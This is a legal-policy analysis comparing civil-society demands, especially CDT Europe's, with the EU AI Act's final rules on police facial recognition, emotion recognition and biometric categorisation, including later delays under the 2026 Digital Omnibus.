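The coalition wanted to ban emotion recognition everywhere, and it gave three main reasons, though not all of them support a ban equally well.

One argument for a ban was that the technology doesn't work. The statement on people on the move called AI lie detectors "pseudo-scientific", and the December 2023 letter claimed that academics had widely discredited emotion recognition. This is a good reason not to let a border guard rely on software to judge whether an asylum seeker is lying. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, since someone could always reply that the software will improve.

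The signatories in 2022 also worried about discrimination, because software that picks out "suspicious" people by how they look would reinforce the suspicion that officers already direct at racialised migrants. For biometric categorisation, this argument is much stronger than the scientific one, because a camera that guesses people's ethnic origin more accurately is more useful to a police force that wants to harass a minority.

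The coalition also pointed to the harm states could do with these tools. Marda (ARTICLE 19) and Jakubowska (EDRi) cited reports that Chinese authorities had used emotion recognition to persecute Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and complained that European companies were selling the same kind of technology to governments. In policing and migration, a person can lose their liberty or their asylum claim because of a wrong reading, and may never learn that software contributed to the decision.

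The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought most of the criticism was misguided and blamed "anti-tech groups" who ignored the benefits. It has a point about how broad the demand was. A ban on all emotion recognition would also prohibit an app that tells a blind user how the person opposite seems to feel, and the coalition's statements make no exception for such an app. Parliament's narrower ban would have allowed it.

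### The amendments

The campaign on these two technologies began with criticism of the Commission's definitions. In August 2021, Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called both definitions inadequate, discussed AI polygraphs together with emotion recognition, and asked for more prohibitions and a way to add to them later.

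The November 2021 statement then asked for a ban on systems that claim to infer emotions or mental states from "physical, physiological, behavioural, as well as biometric data". It listed more than biometric data because EU data protection law generally reserves that term for data that can identify a person, so a company might argue that a pulse reading or a typing rhythm falls outside a definition based on biometric data alone. Parliament later widened its definition in a similar way.

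The coalition proposed a two-part ban on biometric categorisation. The first part would have prohibited using it to track, categorise or judge people in publicly accessible spaces, whatever the categories. This would have covered an advertising screen in a shopping centre that guesses viewers' ages. The second part would have prohibited using it elsewhere to sort people by protected characteristics, gender identity or the kinds of personal data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. This would have covered software that guesses job applicants' religion from their photographs, even in a private office. The coalition also proposed banning what it called AI physiognomy, the practice of inferring character or beliefs from people's bodies.

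The demands were not perfectly consistent. The Reclaim Your Face letter asked MEPs to stop only "discriminatory or manipulative" categorisation, and to "properly address the risks" of emotion recognition rather than ban it. The wording was probably softer because the letter was mainly about RBI. By July 2023 the coalition was again asking for a full ban on emotion recognition and for both parts of the ban on categorisation, and its statement linked to separate Access Now amendment papers on each. The coalition also wanted to ban automated behavioural detection in public spaces. According to the September 2023 statement, that proposal had strong support in Parliament's plenary but didn't make it into the final text.

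### What CDT Europe said about them

CDT Europe said very little in its own name about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Its February 2023 briefing paper is about facial recognition and contains no demand on either. The June 2023 bulletin lists Parliament's bans on both, but only in a summary of Parliament's text. When Ceraulo and Reis said what the Council should prohibit, they named only untargeted facial recognition. They also urged the Council to "take heed" of Parliament's position on the risks that police AI poses to vulnerable groups, which could be read as support for the other bans. In the July bulletin, they covered the definition of AI, the high-risk list and impact assessments, and again asked for nothing on either technology.

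The demands CDT co-signed go further. In the December 2022 statement, the signatories asked for a ban on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in migration. In the December 2023 letter, the signatories condemned governments for trying to keep emotion recognition for policing and migration, and for wanting police to categorise people by race, sexuality, religion or political views. They also defended Parliament's prohibitions in general, which included a ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools. But neither text contains the coalition's demand to ban emotion recognition everywhere. Based on these texts, which it signed with dozens of other groups, CDT Europe can fairly claim to have opposed the use of both technologies by police and border guards.

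## How far did the final law meet these demands?

The AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions, and lets them search recordings under looser rules. CDT Europe won one of its demands almost in full, since the police may not take a decision against someone based only on a match. The coalition failed to win a ban on everyone's use of remote biometric identification (RBI), live or recorded.

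### The deal of December 2023

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reported that some lawmakers still wanted a complete ban, but the negotiators agreed to let the police use RBI in public under certain conditions. Officials settled the technical details by early February 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*, whose headline omits the exceptions. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February and Parliament on 13 March, according to Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan (2024), in *A Series on the EU AI Act*. It appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online.

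Parliament lost most on post RBI. Its text had prohibited searches of recordings under Article 5 unless a judge approved the search in advance and the police could connect it to a specific serious crime. The final law moves these searches to Article 26, which lists the duties of those who deploy high-risk systems. The crime no longer has to be serious, the police can ask for approval after they have started, and private companies face no ban. Parliament still gained the approval requirement, which the Commission's draft had lacked for these searches.

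Parliament gave up its full ban on live scanning but blocked some of what the governments wanted. The final law drops the Council's proposal to allow live scans for any offence with a sentence of at least five years. It keeps threats to critical infrastructure as a ground for live scans only in the preamble, where they qualify if the disruption would endanger people's lives or safety.

### Live scanning by the police

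Under Article 5(1)(h), in the text that the Council of the European Union published, the police may use real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack
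- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years

The Commission's draft had covered all 32 offences from the European arrest warrant, with a sentence threshold of three years. Annex II of the final law draws on the same list but is narrower. The terrorism clause is the loosest of the three exceptions, because an attack need only be foreseeable, not imminent. A government that expects an attack at some point during a summer of football matches could argue that the clause applies.

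Before the first scan, police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database. They must then ask a judge or an independent administrative authority for permission. Whoever decides must see objective evidence or clear indications that the scan is necessary and proportionate, and the scan must be limited in time, place and the people sought. After each use, the police notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which oversees products on sale. Both regulators report to the Commission every year, and it publishes the totals.

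In an urgent case, the police can start scanning first and ask the authority for permission within 24 hours. Recital 35 of the Act limits urgent cases to those where getting permission beforehand is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results. But the Act sets no deadline for the authority's decision, so a scan of a Saturday march could be over before the authority rules on it.

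A country that wants to use the exceptions must pass a law specifying which purposes and offences they cover, and may allow fewer than the Act does. Without such a law, its police may not use live scanning in public places at all. Ireland has an opt-out from EU justice policy, so these rules do not bind it when its police act in fields the opt-out covers.

Article 5(2) also limits live scanning to confirming the identity of "the specifically targeted individual". This resembles CDT Europe's language, but searching for one person still involves scanning every passer-by, which CDT Europe called untargeted.

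### Searches of recordings

Article 26(10) requires police to get authorisation to search recordings for a person suspected or convicted of an offence (European Commission, *Article 26*). They can request it before the search or up to 48 hours afterwards. It can come from a court or an administrative body whose decision is binding and can be reviewed by a court. Police do not need authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

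Under the Act, a detective who searches a database for the face of someone who threw a brick is making an initial identification and doesn't need authorisation. CDT Europe wanted police to need a court order for this search. If the detective already knows who threw the brick and wants to track the suspect through recorded footage from across the city, the Act requires authorisation. CDT Europe's definitions seem to rule this search out altogether. The Act is stricter about the second search than the first, but in both cases it lets the police do more than CDT Europe wanted.

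It is less clear whether the police may scan the recording of the whole march. The Act forbids using post RBI for policing "in an untargeted way, without any link to a criminal offence". The other links it lists are criminal proceedings, a real threat of an offence and the search for a specific missing person. If the words after the comma define "untargeted", one thrown brick is enough of a link for the police to scan all 10,000 marchers. If they don't, any scan of a whole crowd is illegal. The first reading fits the grammar better. But another sentence limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and listing everyone who marched is hardly necessary for finding one person. That limit would probably give a defence lawyer a stronger argument than the ban.

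The police must record each use in the case file, show the records to regulators on request and submit annual reports. CDT Europe had also asked for a requirement that they tell the defence which algorithm they used and which other people it matched, but the Act doesn't include one.

For both live and recorded footage, the police may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. An arrest presumably counts. But because the rule only covers decisions based "solely" on the output, an officer could briefly compare the two photographs and claim that as a second basis.

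### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(f) bans the sale and use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble treats fatigue and pain as physical states rather than emotions, so even without the exception, the ban would not cover a camera that checks whether a lorry driver is falling asleep. The safety exception must therefore cover other uses, and an employer who wants to track stress among warehouse staff could try to rely on it.

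Everywhere else, emotion recognition is high-risk but legal, including in policing and migration, where Parliament had wanted a ban and CDT had joined the coalition in asking for one. When the European Commission looked at the question again in May 2026, its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted numerous requests to widen the ban, several of them concerning sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need to do so, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules fail to protect people, but flagged the issue for further consideration. This is a poor reason, because the high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply and nobody could have had evidence of how well they work.

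Article 5(1)(g) bans the sale and use of systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data to work out their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Parliament's list had also included disability and migration status, which the final law omits. The coalition's proposal to ban all categorisation in public spaces also failed, so advertising screens that guess shoppers' ages are still legal.

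The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The law enforcement exception is more plausibly read narrowly, because the ban concerns categorising people and the exception concerns categorising data. The preamble supports this reading, since its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour. The police could then filter mugshots for red-haired men, but could not use software to guess which marchers are Muslim. The drafting could easily have been clearer, because the quoted words, read on their own, could let the police do anything the paragraph forbids to others.

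### Borders and national security

The final law adopted the Council's position on borders. Article 3 defines a publicly accessible space without mentioning them, but the preamble excludes prisons and border control areas, so the ban on live scanning does not apply there. A preamble is not binding on its own, but courts use it to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. *Cop out*, an earlier Statewatch work on policing, describes how the EU border agency Frontex is deploying new surveillance technologies at the borders and beyond them.

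The law also leaves a gap away from the border, because it bans live scanning only "for the purposes of law enforcement". The preamble confirms that the ban does not apply to public authorities acting for other purposes. If a migration authority scanned a city square for people without papers, and this did not count as law enforcement, only data protection law would restrict the scanning. CDT Europe had asked for a ban that covered migration authorities as well as the police.

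The Council also kept its exclusion for national security, which doesn't cover policing. But national security and policing overlap, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security. Searching for a terrorism suspect at a large event, for example, could count as either.

| Who asked | Demand | Final rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT Europe | Ban police from scanning crowds live, without exceptions | Ban with three exceptions, each needing national law | Partly met |
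| CDT Europe | Ban police from scanning everyone in a recording | Ban on untargeted use without a link to an offence, a threat or a missing person | Partly met |
| CDT Europe | Apply the ban to migration authorities | Ban covers law enforcement only | Unmet |
| CDT Europe | Court approval before police search for one face | Approval up to 48 hours later; none for initial identification | Partly met |
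| CDT Europe | Allow such searches only for listed serious crimes | Any criminal offence | Unmet |
| CDT Europe | No arrest based only on a match | No adverse legal decision based solely on a match | Met |
| CDT Europe | Tell the defence about the algorithm, the photograph and other matches | Police keep records for regulators | Unmet |
| CDT and the coalition | Ban RBI at borders and around detention facilities | Border control and prisons fall outside the live ban | Unmet |
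| CDT and the coalition | Ban emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in migration | Emotion recognition is high-risk; categorising people by certain traits is banned | Partly met |
| Coalition | Ban live and post RBI by all actors | Live ban for police only; post RBI is high-risk | Unmet |
| Coalition | Ban the sale of RBI systems likely to be misused | Ban covers use, not sale | Unmet |
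| Coalition | Ban emotion recognition everywhere | Ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | Partly met |
| Coalition | Ban categorisation in public spaces, and by protected traits elsewhere | Ban for a short list of traits, in all places | Partly met |
| Coalition | No blanket exemption for national security | Full exclusion | Unmet |

### CDT Europe's reading of the law

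In May 2024, CDT Europe's Lazaro Cabrera (2024), in *A Series on the EU AI Act*, welcomed the Act's attention to privacy but repeated the organisation's complaint that the exceptions risk leaving the rule with little effect. She warned that police could collect images at a protest and delay the biometric comparison, so that only the weaker rules on post RBI would apply. She also feared that a police force could escape the limits on live scanning simply by invoking national security. She pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice does not let governments avoid EU law merely by making that claim.

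These are reasonable readings of the Act, but the explainer is unreliable on details. In three places, its discussion of post RBI contradicts its chart comparing post RBI with live scanning.

In the discussion, Lazaro Cabrera correctly concluded that police need a fundamental rights impact assessment for post RBI, because it is high-risk and the police are a public body. But in the chart, she marked the assessment as "not required". She may have meant that the assessment isn't a condition of each authorisation, which is true, but a police lawyer reading only the chart would wrongly conclude that police don't need one.

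The chart also wrongly lists registration as unnecessary. Article 26 requires public authorities to comply with the registration rules and bars them from using unregistered high-risk systems. Police entries go into a part of the database that the public can't see. The chart correctly limits the authorisation requirement to searches for people suspected or convicted of an offence, so police don't need authorisation to search recordings for a missing pensioner. In the discussion, however, Lazaro Cabrera incorrectly wrote that police need it in all cases except initial identification.

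The explainer makes two other errors about live scanning. It says the offences in Annex II need a sentence of at least four years, but the threshold applies to the maximum sentence. An offence with a maximum of five years in prison would qualify even if it usually ends in a fine. The explainer also says police must obtain authorisation within 24 hours in urgent cases, but they only have to request it within that time. Both errors make the law look stricter than it is, which weakens CDT Europe's own case.

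### Campaigners and negotiators

Other campaigners were harsher. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* says that the law "falls far short of the full ban" the network had called for, and that the Act legitimises biometric mass surveillance by allowing it in some settings. In April, AlgorithmWatch (2024) published a joint statement by civil society groups about the Act's "many missed opportunities" to protect rights such as privacy and the presumption of innocence. But EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues that the legal acceptance of bans on some AI could set a global precedent, and it shows activists how to use the law.

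Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two negotiators, said after the final session that "the effort was worth it", according to Biometric Update. The lawmakers give a fuller defence in the Act's preamble, arguing that the exceptions are few and narrow and that the public interest in each outweighs the risks.

That defence is reasonable for live scanning. If a government does nothing, its police are now banned from using it, and a government that wants it has to argue for it in its own parliament. The defence is much weaker for recordings. Live scanning does leave less time to correct mistakes, but that difference doesn't help someone whom the police identify from a recording and put on a list of marchers a week after the march.

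### The rules since 2025

The bans in Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days later. The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the bans, but they are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The rules for enforcing the bans began to apply only on 2 August 2026, and in May of that year member states were still designating the enforcing authorities.

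Some governments have meanwhile tried to legalise more biometric surveillance. Reclaim Your Face published a warning from the Czech digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium, which accused the interior ministry of trying to circumvent the Act with a plan to legalise it at airports. Airports suit such an attempt because they contain both publicly accessible areas and border control.

The biggest change came with the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act. It postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include RBI. Article 26 is in the third of those sections, according to the table of contents at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The amending law leaves the bans on live scanning, emotion recognition and categorisation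 unchanged. Lawmakers were willing to reopen Article 5, however, since they added bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of people without their consent.

The Omnibus delays the limits on post RBI. Until December 2027, the AI Act doesn't require police to get authorisation for searching recordings, forbid untargeted searches, or stop police from relying solely on a match. They must still follow the EU's directive on police data and their own national law. Article 27, on impact assessments, is in the same section and moves to the same date. The assessment should still be compulsory for live scanning, because Article 5 makes it a condition, but a police force could argue that it isn't bound by Article 27 until that article applies.

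The wait may be longer for many police forces. If a system is on the market or in use before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The preamble extends this grace period to further units of the same model. A force could therefore install an old model in 2028 and perhaps search recordings for two more years without the safeguards in Article 26(10).

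Hungary may test these rules. In 2025 it changed its law to let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, with Pride marches the obvious target. Attending one is a petty offence punishable by a fine, far below the four-year threshold in Article 5. If the police scanned such a march live to fine the marchers, they would be breaking the AI Act. If they took photographs and ran them through a database the following week, they would be using post RBI, and the Act's limits on that do not yet apply. Even when they do, a court would have to decide whether a petty offence counts as a "criminal offence" under Article 26(10). Much would depend on how long the police waited, because the final Act still puts no number on a "significant" delay. Lazaro Cabrera warned of nearly this situation in 2024, but she expected police who waited to face weaker rules, and for now the AI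 Act imposes almost none.
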